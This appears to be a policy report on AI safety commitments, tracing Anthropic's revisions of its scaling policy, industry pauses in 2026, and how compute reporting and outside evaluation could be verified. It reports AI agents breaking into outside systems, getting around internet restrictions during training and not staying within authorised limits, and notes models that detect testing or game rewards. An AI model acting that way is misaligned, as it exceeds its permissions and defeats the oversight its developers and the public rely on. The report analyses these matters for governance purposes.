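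The exception also became much broader in 2024. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise was therefore conditional from then on, but the condition appeared only in a footnote.

Anthropic also reported on its own compliance that month (Anthropic, 2026). It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, but it judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, Anthropic said, the shorter deadline had led to rushed work.

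In May 2025, just before it first had to meet its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The stricter safeguards took effect the same month. The company argued that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to trick a public model into answering than to have an employee steal one. That is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

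Even so, Anthropic kept this promise at some expense. It built systems to detect and block questions about biological and chemical weapons, and applied them without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

### What replaced the pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Reaching that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, Anthropic published a rewritten policy that dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. But Anthropic had already begun publishing similar risk reports voluntarily.

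The main change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was to separate what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promised at least its existing ASL-3 protections, but stronger measures, including security against theft by foreign governments, became recommendations for the industry. It replaced its general promise to pause with three promises that depend on competitors.

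| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
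| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, or if Anthropic can't tell how close its competitors are. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The policy also allows Anthropic to continue if the competitor is only close to developing one.

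The new version also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months, in which Anthropic explains why it considers its models safe enough to use. It requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

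### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had expected clear thresholds that would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed one. Governments had moved slowly. One company might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone, and Anthropic cited research by the RAND think tank finding that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic added that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

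Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said another reason for it was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause.

By Zhu's count, Anthropic's explanation of the rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words, but readers could identify only 28 of the 86 material changes from it. Of the 60 changes to existing commitments, 56 weakened them. Anthropic explained that it was giving up hard promises to act alone, but it did not mention that it would stop keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its promises on security audits to another document.

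In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He credits the company with announcing the change before it broke the old rules. In his second article on the new policy, he calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

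In an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the change and ended with a more positive one. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but it would have been tempted to understate how much danger its models added. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise and explain why. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a dramatic warning to governments, and a report admitting high risk while development continues will not have the same effect.

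Critics and defenders disagree partly about how much the old promise was worth. Williams and Freund never thought a pause likely, but they accept that many people took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The company probably gained from this. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many employees joined because Anthropic was known for responsible practices. This resembles the earlier example of a company that promises to halt, benefits at once and faces the burden years later.

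### What happened after the rewrite

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it explained that the threshold for AI research meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not just doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to reach. It also said it remained free to pause. Anthropic did not describe either edit as a significant change in substance, but Zhu found four weakened commitments and one new one in that version.

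Some of the other revisions did not favour the company. Version 3.2 gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and the contents page of the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes.

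Anthropic has also met some of its non-binding goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of target. This is encouraging, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

The most important test came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in documents for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based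 this announcement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models.

Anthropic declared the threshold early once reaching it no longer meant a possible pause, which fits Karnofsky's argument about incentives. But the declaration also required much less of Anthropic than it would have under the old policy. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) lists more monitoring, stronger security and more testing among the policy's measures. Legal pressure may have mattered too, because companies can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus.

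Williams and Freund had argued that if the real problem was competition, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with outside audits and limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that the industry needed to slow down.

### Telling learning from weakening

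Outsiders can judge a revision by taking the situation the company had in mind when it made the promise and comparing what the old and new wording would require it to do. If the new wording requires less, the company's reason should be about danger and not only about cost. Timing also matters, since a company has the most to gain from a change when the old rule is about to apply.

| Change | Reason the company gave | Timing |
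|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three | Rushed tests were less informative | After it missed a deadline by three days |
| Anthropic excludes insiders from its security standard | Insider theft mattered little to the threats concerned | The month the standard first applied |
| Anthropic makes security against foreign governments a recommendation | Very hard for one company to achieve | About nine months before it declared the research threshold met |
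| OpenAI exempts derived models | None in its changelog | No known link to a particular model |
| xAI drops outside testing of its safeguards | None | When it replaced its draft framework |

The longer testing interval seems to be mostly a result of learning. The change on insiders has a reason based on danger, but given its timing, that reason needs support from outside evidence.

Anthropic's case is weaker on security than on pausing. A pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals continue, but better security protects that company's own models from theft whatever its rivals do. Anthropic could answer that thieves would steal a rival's model instead, but this works only if that model is as capable and less well protected, and outsiders would need evidence of both.

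Outsiders can't apply most of the test to OpenAI's exemption or xAI's change because the companies gave no reasons for them. It seems fair to treat such changes as weakenings until the companies explain them, because otherwise a company would do better to stay silent than to give a poor reason.

### Restraint without penalties

In the summer and autumn of 2026, companies also paused work and cancelled a release, although no commitment carried a penalty for going ahead. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India reported the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and Reuters reported the cancelled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

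| Company and date it became public | What it held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and several weeks of its riskier training | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
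| OpenAI, by 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions during training |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests |

Incidents are the best explanation for this restraint. Each decision came within weeks or months of a failure, and the companies mostly stopped the kind of work in which it had occurred. They also had commercial reasons to stop, since few customers want an AI agent that breaks into other people's systems. Accounts differ on some details. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents in which its agents had probed US government websites.

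OpenAI's earlier commitments may have contributed to its pause. Its framework called for a halt at the "Critical" level until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and in early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. But it resumed its largest run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and began releasing it two days later with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. The commitment's effect, if any, was a short pause and tighter access. Anthropic paused some of its work six months after deleting its general promise to pause, so a written promise was not necessary for a company to pause.

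The effect of expected regulation is harder to separate from the effect of the incidents. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies that summer, according to Axios, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. But President Trump was rejecting new restrictions at the time, so the companies probably had more reason to fear investigators and lawsuits than a new law. The White House Accord can't have caused these decisions, because the companies signed it on 29 September, after all of them had been made.

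None of these cases shows a company stopping at a threshold before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic came closer in 2025, when it acted on a written threshold and introduced ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for an incident or for proof that its models had crossed the threshold. But the safeguards were affordable, and once they were in place Anthropic could release its models.

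## How compute reporting lapses and how it can be kept accurate

Developers calculate their own training compute, and the rules on what to include leave them some choice. The reported figure can therefore be disputed, although it seems harder to argue about than a safety threshold because it is a count of operations.

### From the training run to the regulator

A developer can estimate training compute from the model, by multiplying parameters and tokens by six, or from the hardware:

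compute = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in 234 days.

The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. The Commission presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society. Developers should count almost all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and uses only the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and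 the training of a larger model from which it distils a smaller one.

The developer makes its first estimate before the main training run begins. If it expects to pass the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how it reached its figure. The guidelines allow an error of 30% of the reported estimate. Suppose a run will take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% utilisation, but the developer assumes 40%. Its estimate is then 9.6 × 10²⁴, which is within the permitted error and below the threshold, so it does not notify the Commission. It should find the mistake if it tracks the run as the guidelines expect, but outsiders would have no reason to check the estimate.

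The US federal rule began with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a regular reporting schedule in the Federal Register (2024). Developers would have reported every quarter, answered follow-up questions within 30 days and corrected incomplete reports within 14. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each.

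| | US federal rule | EU AI Act | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| **What counts** | A training run | All training, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data | The original run and later training |
| **When a report is due** | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months (proposed) | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold | No compute report |
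| **Who receives it** | Commerce Department | The Commission's AI Office | The state emergency office, which receives incident reports and risk summaries instead |
| **Who can check** | The government had legal power to inspect records and premises | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | The attorney general can go to court |
| **Status** | Revoked in January 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

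California uses compute only to decide which developers its law covers. A developer that believes it is just under the threshold doesn't have to tell anyone. New York's RAISE Act will apply the same threshold from January 2027. It gives oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Small differences in how rules count compute can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ for later reinforcement learning. The model is over California's threshold, but the federal proposal would have covered it only if BIS had treated the two stages as one run. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, so how rules treat later training matters more each year.

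Regulators' powers to check these figures are mostly limited to requesting more documents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined three jurisdictions and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm that reported compute was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

### A duty that lasted 15 months

Compute reporting can fail because a government repeals the duty, because developers report late or incompletely, or because the threshold no longer picks out the models that matter. Repeal is the easiest to see. President Trump ended the American duty after less than 15 months when he revoked Biden's order. BIS had not yet put its quarterly schedule into effect, so it is known to have carried out only one collection, the survey of January 2024.

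One president created the duty by executive order, and the next revoked it the same way. The EU and state duties are in legislation, so legislators would have to vote to remove them, which makes repeal slower but still possible. The EU has already postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports, although it kept the duty to notify large training runs.

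### Late and missing reports

A developer that fails to report is harder to notice than a government that repeals a law. There is already an example under the AI Act, though it concerns training data rather than compute. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, in late August 2026 the AI Office sent binding requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Some may not have been in breach, because developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. But if this many companies did not publish a summary, some could also fail to submit a confidential notification about compute, and outsiders would not find out.

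Governments have a poor record of reporting to the World Trade Organization (WTO), even though they agreed to do it. Each member must report its subsidies by a fixed date or state in writing that it has none. About a quarter of members failed to report in 1995, and in recent rounds more than half have missed the deadline. Some lack the staff to collect the figures. Others are reluctant to give rivals material for a complaint, although under the rules reporting a subsidy does not concede that it is illegal.

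The WTO also lets members report one another's subsidies. In 2011 the United States listed about 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones that the two governments had not reported. It could do this because subsidies usually appear in laws, budgets and announcements. A training run leaves few public traces, so a rival would need other evidence, such as records of chips and electricity.

Research on human rights treaties gives more reason for optimism. Countries that join the UN Convention against Torture must report regularly on their own conduct, and a committee of experts questions them about it in public. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, found that taking part was associated with less torture. They suggest that the reports help local campaigners, journalists and legislators put pressure on the government. Campaigners also send the committee "shadow reports"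 that contradict the official account. Governments willing to report may already have been improving, which could explain part of the result, although Creamer and Simmons tried to allow for this.

Self-reporting in human rights seems to work because it has an outside audience. BIS promised to treat its compute reports as confidential, and the Commission protects business secrets too. There are good reasons for this, but compute reports can't have the same effect if nobody outside the regulator sees them.

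Reports that arrive on time may still be wrong. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the toxic emissions that US plants reported with measurements from government air monitors. For some chemicals, the plants reported large cuts, but the monitors did not record matching declines. King and Lenox used the same kind of reports to study the chemical industry's code. Researchers could find the discrepancy only because the companies did not own the monitors.

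### When 10²⁶ no longer means the same thing

A developer can report on time and accurately to a permanent regulator, and the report may still be of little use because the threshold is out of date. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP will take

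10²⁶ / rᵗ

after t years. With r = 3, it takes 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. The table adds 10 as an example from the middle of that range.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
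| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Even at the lowest rate, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed his order would need about 3 × 10²⁴ by the end of 2026, which is below both the EU and American thresholds. At the highest rate, after two years, 100 H100 chips could reproduce it in a week.

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure comes from work by Ho and colleagues (2024) on how well language models up to 2023 predicted text. Higher estimates tend to come from comparing the test scores of newer and older models, so they can include gains from better data and from distilling a stronger model. Catching up with a known capability may also take much less compute than reaching it first. A sixtyfold yearly fall probably can't continue for long, but if a regulator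 reviews its threshold only every few years, one unusual year could leave that threshold badly out of date.

Developers can also reach high capability while staying below a threshold by building on existing models or letting a model compute for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU and US thresholds don't count the compute a model uses after training. Neither practice is necessarily evasion, since both are ordinary ways to make a model cheaper or better.

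Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still classify ESM3 as a systemic risk, because the AI Act allows it to designate models below the threshold. The separate American threshold for biological models, 10²³ FLOP, would have covered a model of this size without a special designation.

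### Whether a threshold should rise or fall

The efficiency figures give a regulator a reason to lower its threshold over time if it is concerned with a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon. But the AI Act is concerned with models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as AI improves. A regulator with that aim has a reason to raise its threshold if leading developers move to runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Regulators therefore need to decide which aim a threshold serves before they can write a sensible rule for updating it.

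*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Researchers haven't agreed on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews proposals for international agreements, four of which set a level of training compute above which developers would have to stop. The levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

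The law also affects how quickly a threshold can change. The European Commission can revise the EU threshold through a delegated act, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this approach as a model because it doesn't require a new law. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, but the FAQ gives no timetable. In California, a state department will recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature can ignore them.

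### Registering chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into following new chips, finding hidden ones, and checking what known chips are doing. A registry is mainly for following new chips. The manufacturer records the serial number and buyer of every AI chip. The buyer reports where it has installed the chip and whether it later sells or moves it. The registry's staff compare these reports with the manufacturer's sales records and visit a sample of sites to check whether the chips are there.

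The AI chip industry is unusually easy to track because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Chips are harder to track once they are sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had matched only 15% of all the chips to particular data centres, though it was looking just for large sites.

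A registry gives regulators an upper limit to compare with a developer's report. Suppose a developer reports a run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the registry lists 100,000 H100s under its name. At 50% utilisation for 90 days, these chips could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The report is therefore possible, but the remaining capacity would be enough for three more runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer may have used it to serve customers or run small experiments, but regulators would need records of the chips' workloads to find out.

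### Declaring and inspecting data centres

BIS's proposal would also have required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. In an international system, an owner would declare a site's location, chips and power supply. Analysts would compare the declaration with satellite images and electricity records, and inspectors would then visit to count chips and check serial numbers. Many proposals also include "challenge inspections", which another party can request at a site it suspects.

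Large sites are fairly easy to find because they need a lot of cooling. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The training times in the table assume 50% utilisation.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | What an outside observer might notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
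|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to hide | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for the building's size | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 234 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very little; it fits in a 12-metre container | More than 6 years |

Better training methods make this problem much worse. If a dangerous capability needs 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵, a site with 1,000 chips can produce it in 23 days. The regulator would have to lower its threshold, and the relevant sites would be hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

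Larger sites may also go undetected if they are deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. They acknowledge that their detection limit depends on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Nuclear inspections give a rough idea of what inspecting data centres would cost. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, covers about 1,300 sites and spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on this work. One estimate from 2023 put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, which was probably too low. AI inspections might cost more per site, because nuclear material is easier to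 weigh and seal, while a company can switch a chip to a different task within seconds.

### Records from cloud providers and chips

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A regulator could require providers to confirm their customers' identities, keep these records and report any customer whose use could exceed the threshold. The regulator could then compare the provider's figures for N and L with the developer's. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024), BIS proposed identity checks in early 2024, before its proposal on developers.

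Reporting by cloud providers works best for developers that rent all their chips from one independent provider. Google has its own cloud business, so it would be reporting on itself. A customer could also split its work among several providers so that none of them sees a run above the threshold. A regulator could catch this by combining the records, but only if the customer used the same identity and every provider's country cooperated.

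Hardware-based reporting could provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about the workload. In one version, the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, together with the data and settings it used. The chips keep a protected record that ties those copies to the time when the chips ran. An inspector repeats a few short stretches of the training and checks whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. If they do, the developer probably did the training it declared. Other devices could measure power and network traffic from outside the chips, which might help with older chips that lack suitable security features.

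| Check | Readiness | Main costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Makers have sales records, but there is no international registry | Modest for new chips; tracing old ones takes much more work | What the chips do |
| Declarations and inspections | Possible now for large sites, if owners and governments allow access | Inspectors, travel and security clearance | Small or hidden sites |
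| Cloud records | Providers have billing data; regulators need a common format | Identity checks and combining records | Privately owned chips and divided runs |
| Hardware-based reporting | Designs and early prototypes, with important parts unfinished | New chips or added devices, and repeated training | Unregistered chips and tampering |

Seven of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed included a chip location registry, and five included reports of compute use. They are optimistic about checking known chips, since inspectors could, as a last resort, shut down a site if they could not tell what it was doing. That may be technically true, but their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and a government is unlikely to let foreign inspectors turn off a data centre that its hospitals or armed forces depend on.

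### When transparency threatens security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains why governments refuse checks even when both sides would gain from an agreement. A state must reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but the same information may help the rival attack it or overcome its defences. If convincing the rival requires more transparency than the state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

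The checks on compute reports that provide the best evidence tend to expose the most. A government loses little by declaring large data centres, because satellite images and building permits already show where many of them are. Advance notice of training runs is more sensitive, because a rival can learn from it when a stronger model may arrive. Inspectors who enter a site may learn how to break into its network or disrupt its power. Repeating part of a training run is riskier still if the inspector needs the developer's data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

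Controls built into chips raise a different fear, that another country could use them to spy on a data centre or turn it off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Both countries would need to be able to inspect a reporting device's design, and even then each might suspect that the manufacturer had added something later.

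The conflict is less severe when a developer reports to its own government, which has less reason to sabotage the developer's work. Governments could then exchange compute totals instead of technical records. But each government would believe the other's totals only if it trusted the other not to help its own developers cheat. Methods that prove a fact about a training run without revealing the model or data could eventually reduce this problem. For now, governments would probably have to begin with large sites and accept less certainty about what happens inside them.

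### A reporting system that would be harder to neglect

The reports should go to a permanent office created by legislation, with its own budget. The EU's AI Office, which is supported by a panel of 60 independent experts, is the nearest existing example. For an international agreement, a small secretariat could collect a yearly compute total from each government and publish a list of those that had not reported. A government could still repeal its national law, but the other parties would know by the next reporting deadline.

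The most useful parts of the BIS proposal would fit such a system well. Developers would give notice before a large run and file the actual figures afterwards, including chip numbers, running time, utilisation and locations. They would correct incomplete reports by a fixed date. BIS also proposed that a developer with nothing new to report should confirm this for seven quarters in a row. This would let the office distinguish a developer with nothing new to report from one that has not replied.

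The law could keep the threshold current by cutting it to a third of its value each year unless the office published reasons for another figure. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would become 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year. The threshold would fall even if the office did nothing, whereas the EU's stays the same until the Commission acts. Reviews every six months would limit the error, although at the sixtyfold annual rate the compute needed would still fall nearly eightfold between reviews.

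A falling threshold would soon cover many small developers. Developers of models above it should therefore have to file only a short report, while tests of what a model can do would decide which developers have heavier duties. The office would also need the power to call in a model below the threshold, as the Commission can. This would let it deal with specialised models like ESM3 without requiring reports from every university laboratory.

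Someone other than the developer should check each figure. The office could compare chip numbers with manufacturers' records, running time with cloud or electricity records, and reports from a sample of sites with inspectors' counts. It could ask questions whenever a difference exceeded the permitted error. Employees may notice things that don't appear in these records, such as a run that managers have split to keep it below the threshold. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel that the EU already has for them.

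Publishing who reported on time, along with compute figures in broad ranges, would give journalists and legislators information they could use without revealing a developer's methods. The office could keep the detailed records private. Checks like these would also expose false reports sooner, which makes cheating less attractive in the models of repeated dealings.

This system would deal with late reports better than with hidden training. A government could still protect a favoured developer, and a site with a few thousand chips could escape notice, particularly if its owner bought them before the registry began. Developers could also keep gaining capability from existing models and from running models for longer when they are used, which a count of training operations largely misses. Even if the office proved a report false, it would still need someone willing to impose a penalty.

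## How threshold commitments could be made to last

Checks on compute can expose a false report, but a developer that expects to lose little from exposure may file one anyway. Safety thresholds have the same problem. In the earlier example, a company that promises to halt loses 3 by stopping and 1 by breaking its promise, so it carries on even if everyone can see it. A mechanism that makes the promise last has to reduce what the company gains by breaking it, reduce what the company loses by keeping it, make discovery more likely or increase the loss that follows discovery.

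### Terms that leave less room

A precise trigger makes it harder for a company to deny that it has reached a threshold, but a number alone isn't precise enough. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate at which AI improves. In November 2026 the company let METR publish an estimate of its rate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Whether that counts as a doubling depends on rules that thresholds rarely spell out.

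| Possible rule | Has the company reached the threshold? |
|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | No, it is 1.9 |
| The upper end of the interval is at least 2 | Yes, it is 2.8 |
| The lower end of the interval is at least 2 | No, it is 1.5 |
| Only the acceleration caused by AI counts | If AI caused two-thirds of it, the best estimate is 1.6, so no |

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI but did not settle on an exact share, so the two-thirds is only an example. Informed readers did disagree. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version of the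 same report, where it gave a best estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that it had passed 2.

A better trigger would specify the tests, the baseline period, who does the calculation and whether an uncertain result counts as crossing the threshold. Using the upper end of the uncertainty interval makes sense if missing a real danger is worse than adding safeguards too early, but it will cause more false alarms.

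Precise tests become outdated, so the commitment needs a review on a fixed date. This makes a company less likely to reconsider a threshold only when it is about to reach it. Zhu's proposed list of every material change, and whether it tightened or loosened the commitment, would then let outsiders see what the review had done.

A notice period before any weakening takes effect would address timing more directly. If a company expects to reach a threshold in three months but must give six months' notice, it can still announce a looser rule, but the old one will apply when its model reaches the threshold. California's 30-day rule for publishing changes informs the public but doesn't delay the change. The notice period must also apply to changes to the notice requirement itself, or the company could remove that requirement first. Stronger safeguards should take effect at once, and an outside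 evaluator could approve an urgent correction if an old rule turned out to be dangerous.

All these terms are easy to adopt. They reduce what a company gains by reinterpreting or rewriting a promise, but they do little to stop a company that is willing to break it openly.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator mainly raises the chance of discovery. Until recently, evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm while staff use it inside the company, and the danger often depends as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Some models also detect when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may not show how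 they behave in use.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to employee-level access among those that followed the September 2026 pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's pilots are narrower. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

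CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second have more access and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. METR is at the third level, with wider access still and similar publishing rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is still at the first. A promise of "independent evaluators" could mean any of the three, so a commitment meant to last should specify the level of access.

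Evaluators also need a definite question to answer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas for its work at OpenAI:

- whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control
- whether tests can provoke such behaviour
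- whether it happens when staff use the model
- whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

Evaluators could report whether the evidence supports a company's claim to be below a threshold, which is more useful than a general review of its safety work.

### What evaluators may publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took about 11 weeks and drew on internal data and interviews. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all the evidence METR had.

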